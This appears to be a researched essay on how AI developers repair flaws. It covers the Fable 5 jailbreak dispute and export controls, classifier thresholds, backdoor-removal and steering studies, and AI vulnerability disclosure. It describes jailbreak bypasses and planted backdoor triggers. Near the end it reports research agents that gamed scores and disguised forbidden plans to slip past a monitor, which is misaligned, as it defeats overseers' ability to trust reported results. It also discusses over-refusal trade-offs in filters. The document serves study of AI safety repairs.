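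David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, although it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

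A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard of any national security threat. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts fit the reported phone calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. He probably declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, so it matters more whether he was right about the bypass.

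Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these findings are right, the demonstrated results gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

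The administration thought the bypass unlocked much more capability. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Sacks found it hard to understand how anyone could say such a jailbreak wasn't serious.

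Anthropic's comparison doesn't completely settle how far the bypass reaches, because strong and weak models can both find a simple vulnerability. A better test would use the same technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

Two outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security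 chief, said he had also reviewed the research. He saw "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction, according to TechSpot (2026).

Moussouris's conclusion calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her credentials are strong and Stamos reached a similar conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to check because officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*).

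The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but the government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and some critics suspected retaliation, which Sacks denied.

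Anthropic also warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. An official told Axios that other models posed less risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability. That reply is reasonable in principle, since a gap in a safeguard matters more when the model is more dangerous, but it supports the government's case only if the gap gave access to the dangerous capabilities.

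### A filter instead of a new model

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved safety classifier to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It did not report changing the model's weights. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Even with more time, changing the weights might have been the wrong fix. Finding vulnerabilities is a large part of what Mythos 5 is for, and defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. The flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, which let the public use that ability in a way Anthropic had meant to prevent.

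A classifier also makes the second condition, finding the cause, easier to meet. OpenAI had to work out which training changes had made GPT-4o flatter people. Anthropic needed enough examples of the unwanted behaviour to train a filter, but did not need to know which weights produced it.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That would be weak protection against an attacker who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also monitors use of the model to catch people who keep trying, and at launch it required business customers to let it keep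 their data for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and to some extent it did. These false alarms are easier to contain than the side effects of further training, because a filter can block good answers but cannot make the model itself worse at mathematics, and Anthropic can loosen it.

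### The safety margin

Anthropic had expected Fable 5 to refuse some harmless requests. The model's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could come from either an attacker or a defender. They also block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble the ambiguous ones. Anthropic calls this third group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

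The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for how harmful it looks and blocks any that score at or above a threshold. In one day it receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones, or 10,000 for each harmful one stopped. If a false alarm costs a user $1 worth of time, the second step is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request does more than $10,000 of damage on average. At the strictest setting, only about one in 500 blocked requests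 is harmful.

The margin is also meant to limit what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose nearly all requests that could really help an attacker score 60 or more, and someone finds a trick that lowers any request's score by 25 points. With a threshold of 60, the trick gets requests that should score between 60 and 84 past the filter, and many of those are dangerous. With a threshold of 30, it gets only those between 30 and 54 past, and nearly all of those are harmless. A trick that lowered scores by 40 points would get some dangerous requests past either threshold.

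Anthropic's defence is, in effect, that Amazon found a 25-point trick and the margin worked. It puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category, separate from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole range. The administration described a bypass that opened Mythos's full abilities, which would fit the universal category. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that someone probably would eventually.

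### What "fix it" can mean

"Fix it" has a fairly clear meaning for the reported technique, because Anthropic can run the technique many times against the new classifier and count how often it works, and the government can repeat the test. People may still disagree about whether blocking it over 99 percent of the time is enough.

Some officials seem to have wanted more than one jailbreak fixed. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cites an official's complaint to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur, and suggests that the government may have been demanding a model that nobody could jailbreak. Gadget Review, a weaker source, reports that the National Security Agency says jailbreaks of the model exist, and that the White House wanted Anthropic to test proactively instead of waiting for reports. It isn't clear how many officials wanted every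 jailbreak closed, because Sacks publicly demanded a fix for only one.

There is no agreed test for whether every jailbreak has been closed. The Heartbleed patch covered every possible overlong request because the fault was entirely a mismatch between two numbers, which the patch compared. No comparable property separates a dangerous request to a language model from a harmless one. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, and the same words can come from a defender or an attacker.

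More testing helps only up to a point. If testers try 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a collection and none works, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attacks in that collection would succeed. But a determined attacker needs only one attack that works, and the testers have learned little about attacks outside the collection.

Nobody held ordinary software to this standard either. Customers expected Microsoft to patch the vulnerability that Slammer used, not to prove that SQL Server contained no others. But programmers can sometimes rule out a whole class of faults, for instance by using a language that checks lengths automatically. AI developers have no equivalent yet for jailbreaks. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance is currently impossible for any developer, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has given a similar warning about prompt injection, a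 related attack.

The government eventually lifted the controls without insisting on a model free of jailbreaks. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick's letter lifting them said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. These continuing duties resemble a promise to keep issuing patches more than a certificate that the product is safe.

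The letter based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that an export ends up with someone who should not have it. That wording gives other developers no threshold to aim for. The process for imposing the controls was also unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which might at least give both sides a common vocabulary.

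### A repair within weeks

Anthropic made the repair quickly, training the new classifier and sharing it with government testers within about three weeks of Amazon's warning. Customers didn't have to install anything, unlike the administrators who needed the SQL Server patch. Delivering the fix was slightly more complicated than for GPT-4o, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, and Anthropic had to restore access there separately.

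This speed depends on the developer hosting the model, since anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's classifier. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, in which case a filter on one hosted model would give only temporary protection. The filter could still help by giving defenders time to find and patch vulnerabilities with the stronger model.

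Scientific American reports that Mozilla had already used an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in the Firefox browser. For this reason, more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Withdrawing the newer models protected people from attackers who might have used the bypass, but it also took away a tool for removing vulnerabilities. No public evidence shows that anyone used the bypass to do harm, so it is hard to say whether the withdrawal made people safer.

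### Loosening the filters

Anthropic kept changing the classifiers after Fable 5 returned, and its main announced changes made them less strict. The company had launched the model with almost every biology query blocked because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. The same knowledge is often useful in medicine. For example, the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that perfecting the classifier before launch would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

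Anthropic was still shipping first and patching later, but it chose to ship a filter that refused too much rather than one that missed dangerous requests. Over-refusal annoys users and shuts out people with legitimate work, but users notice it immediately and complain. A missed dangerous request may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. Starting too strict and loosening later therefore makes the first and fifth conditions easier to meet, though it is less helpful to the biologists, who had to wait.

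For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. If the strictest filter in the illustration improved by the same amount, it would block 7,500 harmless requests a day instead of 50,000.

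A developer can get such a reduction by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it did the first. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give a rate of missed requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version misses more of them. Work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model.

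Anthropic changed the cyber filter in September with a new version of the model, Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. This is partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits. In June, Amazon's technique had mostly got the model to identify vulnerabilities, so within three months Anthropic was openly allowing much of the behaviour that had led to the withdrawal.

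The change fits Moussouris's view that this was mostly useful defensive work, and it makes Anthropic's June repair look partly like a concession to the government. But the company may have become more confident in its other safeguards, and it kept the ban on the most dangerous step. Vendors of ordinary software would rarely turn a patched vulnerability into a feature, but the developer of a classifier sets the policy that separates a flaw from permitted use and can change it.

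Anthropic also loosened its monitoring. It is building a system that stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, and in the meantime eligible customers no longer have to let Anthropic keep that data. Anthropic says that tests by its own staff and outside organisations have found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic itself decides which ones count as critical.

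## Experiments on repairing a model's learned behaviour

Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by training a better filter, and OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring older weights and later training a new model. Neither company showed that it could remove a flaw from a model's weights without changing anything else. Researchers can check whether this is possible by making a single repair and running the same tests before and after to see what else changed.

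### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

A programmer who finds the faulty line usually knows where to make the repair. Researchers had similarly assumed that the way to change a piece of knowledge in a language model was to find the weights that store it and change those. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights in 28 successive layers.

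The researchers first used a method called causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the model. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle", the probability dropped to 0.001. They then repeated the scrambled run, but restored the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, those layers carried the fact. A recovery to 0.5, for instance, would score (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54, where 1 means full recovery.

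Next they used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact with a false one, trying different layers in turn. The edits didn't work best in the layers that carried the fact, as would be expected if location mattered. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing score and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 percent.

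Average edit success was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task to recover the expected link between the tracing score and edit success. In one variant the score did help to predict success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the score.

This result partly helps with the second condition, finding the cause, because a developer can apparently change a model's answers without knowing where it stores the underlying information. But that also means a successful edit doesn't prove that the developer has found the cause. The Heartbleed patch confirmed the diagnosis because the leak stopped once the program compared the two lengths, whereas only further tests can show what an edit to a model did. The result also may not carry over to behaviour, since the location of the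 Space Needle is much narrower than a tendency to flatter people.

### From one bad answer to a hidden trigger

A backdoor is probably the flaw in a language model that most resembles a software vulnerability. It is a hidden association that someone has planted in the weights. The model refuses harmful requests as usual, but complies when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a certain phrase. A user who comes across the trigger by accident sees only one unsafe answer. If the developer trains the model to refuse only that request, the trigger will still work with all the others.

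*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that starts from a single report of an unsafe answer. The developer has the weights, the prompt and the unsafe answer, but does not know whether a trigger was involved. The developer first calculates how strongly the probability of the unsafe answer depends on each word fragment in the prompt. A trigger should stand out because the answer depends on it much more than on ordinary words. An automatic procedure then sorts the fragments into a high and a low group and treats the high group as the suspected trigger. In most of the experiments, it found more than 90 percent of the real trigger, and between 9 and 19 percent of what it flagged was not part of the trigger.

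The second step is a short round of training that uses 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. The model learns to refuse the harmful ones with and without the suspected trigger. The training also penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless prompts, and to harmful prompts without the trigger.

In one test on a Llama model, Patcher reduced the share of triggered requests that got unsafe answers from 96 percent to practically zero. Among the ten rival methods, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) reduced it only to 93 percent and ROME to 92 percent, while the method from the 2025 paper *Patching LLM Like Software* left it at 96 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, since ROME was made for correcting facts and the 2025 method for failures that nobody had planted. Still, across four everyday tasks and five kinds of backdoor in the Llama model, Patcher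 never left more than 5 percent of triggered requests with unsafe answers. The model's accuracy on those tasks fell by one to five percentage points.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the triggered examples, the backdoor still worked 88 to 96 percent of the time, because the training only repeated refusals the model could already make. Without the penalty for other changes, the backdoor almost disappeared, but so did the model's usefulness, which a developer who tested only the backdoor would have missed. The model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell from about 95 percent to 49 percent, no better than guessing.

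Knowing the cause was necessary to repair the backdoor, but not sufficient. When Gao and colleagues gave the exact trigger to Mudjacking, an older repair method, the backdoor still worked 10 to 32 percent of the time. Even so, knowing which part of the input set off the flaw helped a great deal. This qualifies the result on editing facts, where knowing which layer stored a fact did not help.

Patcher's results are encouraging, and the method is fast, taking about 23 minutes to repair a model with 32 billion weights. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so there was always a distinct cause to find. When they planted two independent triggers and put both in the reported prompt, a single round of repair could remove only the more prominent one, and they had to run the method again. Waymo's school bus fix may have fallen short for a similar reason. GPT-4o's flattery had no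 known trigger phrase and seems to have come from the overall balance of its training.

The method also assumes that refusal is always the right response to a harmful request. That assumption would fit poorly with ambiguous requests like those in the Fable 5 dispute. Automated judges scored the answers without human checks.

### Harmless requests close to a repaired flaw

Patcher's creators measured side effects mainly on everyday tasks, but a repair may do most of its damage to the model's responses to harmless requests that resemble the harmful one. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this.

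The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreak tests, removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. A classifier picked out the answers that seemed to give real help with something harmful, another model ranked them, and people reviewed the highest-ranked ones. The researchers kept the 50 most serious failures for each model. These 400 failures came from 309 different prompts, 241 of which appear for only one model. One model's worst failures are therefore a poor guide to another's, although the same prompt may have caused milder failures in other models.

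For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 related prompts. As an invented example, suppose the original prompt was a request for instructions on picking a neighbour's lock. Nineteen of the related prompts are versions of the same request, either reworded, translated into French or Spanish, or with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five keep the form of the request but make it harmless, such as "Give me instructions for painting my neighbour's fence." The last five reuse the suspicious words harmlessly, such as "Who invented the lock pick?" After a good repair, the model refuses the original and its 19 variants but still answers the ten harmless prompts.

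Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods that steer the model while it runs, without changing its weights. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a set of internal values called activations. Researchers can work out how these values typically differ between refusing and complying, and push them towards refusal. The simplest method, AST, applies this push to every prompt. CAST applies it only if the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the push to each prompt, and AlphaSteer is designed to make it vanish for harmless ones.

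These 400 repairs relied on shared patches. CAST, for example, learned to recognise harmful prompts from 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each model, and the researchers then applied the same patch to all 50 failures.

CAST's result on Llama 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, shows why the harmless prompts matter. The 50 failures were used to produce 1,000 harmful prompts, including the originals, and 500 harmless ones. The patch raised the share of harmful prompts the model refused from 31.2 to 81.5 percent, or about 500 more prompts. But it also lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 97.1 to 70.8 percent, or about 130 fewer prompts.

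The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its score barely changed, falling from 68.28 to 68.21 percent. Anyone who checked only the harmful prompts and the exam would have missed the damage.

How much this damage matters depends on how often people make such requests, which PatchBench doesn't measure. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmless requests of this kind. The patch would block another 263, or about 0.03 percent of all requests. That would hardly show in the company's overall statistics, but it would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as locksmiths, chemistry teachers and nurses who ask about overdoses.

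The table shows this result and three others.

| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Nearby harmless prompts answered | Change in exam score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| Llama 8B | CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Qwen 3B | None | 40.1% | 98.6% | |
| Qwen 3B | AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 32.2% | 99.2% | |
| Mistral 7B | AdaSteer | 77.2% | 96.0% | −11.85 |
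| Gemma 4B | None | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| Gemma 4B | AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |

AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B is probably the best result of the experiment, but about one harmful prompt in thirteen still got through. AdaSteer on Mistral 7B did the opposite of CAST on Llama 8B. It affected almost none of the harmless prompts near the failures but lowered the model's exam score by nearly 12 points. A developer needs both tests because a repair can do well on one and badly on the other.

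The earlier example about repair costs did not estimate q, the chance that a fix creates a new flaw, for language models, but PatchBench provides a rough estimate for steering. The share of harmless prompts answered and the exam score both fell in all 16 combinations of method and model. If a loss of more than 4 points on either test counts as a new flaw, all 16 patches created one. q would then be 1, and in the example early release was already no longer worthwhile at 0.8. A developer might well tolerate a loss of 4 or 5 points, though, in which case no further fix would be needed.

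This figure has other limitations. The four main models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and found the same kind of trade-off, but the methods ranked differently. With AST, by far the bluntest method on the small models, Scout still answered 94.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 74.8 percent with AlphaSteer. So a developer can't assume that a repair method tested on one model will behave the same way on another. The automatic grader also agreed with human judges only 92.6 percent of the time and tended to overlook refusals, so the models may have refused slightly more harmless requests than reported.

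The same 30 prompts could also test a separate filter. Anthropic's published figure for the new Fable 5 classifier covers only the harmful half of such a test.

The most important limitation is that none of these methods retrains the model. Developers usually repair behaviour with further post-training, which may work better than steering.

### Ten flaws reduced by training

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more favourable results for training and provides the best evidence so far that developers can repair learned behaviour. The work comes largely from Anthropic, which would benefit if such repairs were practical.

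The study covers ten flaws, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks, social bias and claims that a source doesn't support. For each flaw, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the other four. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to use a stronger model to write the training answers.

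Each flaw had three to five tests, and the agents' score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result they closed. If a model answers honestly 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, it has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on all three tests scores 0.5. One that closes 90, 60 and 0 percent of the gap has the same ordinary average but scores zero. The agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every test, which is hard to do by learning the quirks of one.

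Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the repairs also worked on new variants of each flaw.

- They kept one test for each flaw hidden from the agents, with different subject matter, scenarios or format. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten flaws.
- They used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents its own scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns. The repaired models behaved better for almost every flaw and length of conversation.
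- They trained larger models with the same methods, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the improvement carried over.

This is considerably more than OpenAI published about its repair of sycophancy in GPT-5. But the repairs were partial. For sycophancy, the best method closed 26 percent of the gap. For deception, the best one closed 82 percent on the tests the agents worked on. But on Petri's deception scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, the method the researchers selected only lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7. The same audit showed a much bigger improvement for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. That score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

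The researchers tested for side effects on general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow exact instructions, such as a word limit. They rejected any method that made a model clearly worse on one of these. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics in seven. Instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them.

None of these ten drops is statistically conclusive by itself, because with only 200 test prompts the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Together they are stronger evidence. If the repairs had no real effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The true probability is higher, because all ten repairs used the same prompts and several started from the same model. Even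 so, it seems likely that the repairs weakened instruction-following.

Repairs might reduce instruction-following because a model that learns to hold its ground against a pushy user may also learn to ignore whatever users add to their requests, including legitimate instructions. The agent with the best method for repairing deception anticipated this and built pairs of training examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything. It also added examples in which the model had to obey harmless formatting instructions. The selected repair for deception was still among the five with the largest drops in instruction-following.

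### Why retraining on reported errors is not enough

One follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the common practice of retraining a model on reported errors is a weak way to repair sycophancy. The researchers limited the agents to plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents never closed more than 6 percent of the gap, no matter how they chose or constructed the examples.

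The result rose to 18.7 percent when the agents could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, which carry more information than a single example answer. With no restrictions, it reached 26.4 percent. The winning method took a copy of the model, pushed its activations away from the direction associated with sycophancy, and trained the original to imitate this less sycophantic copy. Knowledge of the model's internals did help, but the useful knowledge was of a direction in the activations rather than a location in the weights. The researchers ran each version only once, on one small model, so the exact figures could easily change.

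The number of tests the developer uses matters even more. When the agents worked on prompt injection with only one test, they closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same flaw, the repaired model closed 2 percent of the gap on one and got worse on the other. Three more teams each worked on jailbreaks with a single test. They all did well on their own test, but the average change on the tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

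This is a problem for releasing first and patching later, because a developer often starts with only one reported failure. One test of the Heartbleed patch was good evidence of how the patched software would handle any overlong request, but a language model can pass the test for a reported jailbreak and still fail on the next one.

Using only one test also rewards over-refusal. On one jailbreak test, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80 percent of the gap, while those that passed closed 29 percent. One repaired model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. PatchBench found the same trade-off with steering, so it can't just be a weakness of steering.

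### Repairing several flaws at once

A developer would never finish repairing a model if every repair brought back an earlier flaw. To check for this, the researchers had twelve agents work on ten flaws together for a week, once on a model with 32 billion weights and once on a model with 72 billion. The list of flaws was slightly different and included help with self-harm and emotional reliance on the model.

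In these experiments, reducing one measured flaw seldom brought back another. Many versions became a little worse on one flaw while improving on others, but only two of 340 versions of the smaller model, and none of 227 versions of the larger one, became significantly worse on any of the ten flaws.

The repairs often made the model refuse too many harmless requests. For the smaller model, the best version that passed every check closed very roughly a fifth of the gap across the ten flaws. Another version scored more than twice as high, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 had this problem. They note that a week of searching doesn't rule out better repairs that avoid it.

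They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is quick, but it is easier to improve a model that has had little safety training than to remove a flaw that survived all of it, as flaws found after release normally have. Sonnet 5 had also used the same audit to choose among its attempts.

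### Cheap repairs and missing tests

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that train the models, whereas the study paid human researchers $150 an hour. It took the agents an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and they did so on all seven flaws for which the researchers had proposed a repair. The comparison favoured the agents, because each researcher had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Even so, the cost of finding a repair seems to be falling quickly. If Arora and colleagues are right about patches, developers may use some of this progress to release models earlier instead of making them safer.

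Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving the developer wrongly confident that a model is safe. This is most likely where people cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that already have tests, so the warning is less relevant to their results, but those results are also harder to generalise to flaws without tests.

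Even with clear tests, some agents tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few agents had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports as its best were flagged. The researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

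The larger difficulty is that an agent can't reduce a flaw that nobody measures. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a team of such agents could have started only after users complained and someone turned the complaints into a test. The paper lists unknown and rare flaws as one way its approach could fail.

It is also unclear how long the repairs last. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in commercial use would normally receive. Microsoft undid its SQL Server patch by shipping an old file in a later update. A later round of training could similarly undo a learned repair, but there would be no old file to identify as the cause, and the developer would notice only by rerunning the tests for that flaw.

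## Carrying vulnerability disclosure over to AI flaws

The agents that Chen and colleagues used could repair only flaws that someone had already noticed and turned into a test. In software, outsiders find many of the flaws, and the industry has spent decades working out how they should report them. AI developers have adopted parts of this reporting system, mainly for flaws that resemble ordinary security problems.

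### What disclosure added to patching

Someone who reports a vulnerability only to the vendor cannot make the vendor act, so coordinated disclosure limits how long the vulnerability stays secret. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, allows 90 days.

Publishing a vulnerability seems to make vendors patch it faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 percent chance of finishing its patch on any day, the average wait would be 100 days; at 2.5 percent, it would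 be 40. People don't choose at random which vulnerabilities to publish, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities.

A shorter deadline isn't always better. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) points out that how long a vendor has before disclosure affects the quality of its patch as well as the speed. Shellshock's first patch was incomplete, and a vendor in a hurry is presumably more likely to release one like it.

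Disclosure also needs a way of naming vulnerabilities. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given them public numbers. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160, and a hospital, a printer manufacturer and a company that sells scanning software can use that number to be sure they mean the same defect. As Cattell and colleagues explain, authorised organisations issue numbers for their own areas, and MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the programme, settles disputes.

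A second system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10 to help administrators decide what to patch first. The scores need careful reading because they depend on the formula used. The US National Vulnerability Database originally gave Heartbleed only 5.0 because the formula at the time treated the leaked memory as a partial loss of confidentiality. A later version gives it 7.5.

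### Where outsiders can report an AI flaw

Many AI companies have no reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found none for 96 companies, or 36 percent, and only 48 companies explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies whose policies did address AI were much more willing to accept reports of some problems than others.

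| Type of problem | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as keeping data confidential | 91% |
| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 90% |
| Inputs altered to make a model err (adversarial examples) | 80% |
| Hidden instructions that a model obeys (prompt injection) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 17% |

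Companies' disclosure policies mostly covered the kinds of problems that a software security team would recognise. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these companies and found that most incidents concerned the content of a model's answers, which the policies were least likely to cover.

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It points users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The experiments by Chen and colleagues give Google some support, since repairs aimed at one jailbreak test did little for jailbreaks in other tests. But a flaw that takes a long time to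 fix is still worth hearing about, and a researcher can't describe a jailbreak method with a thumbs-down button.

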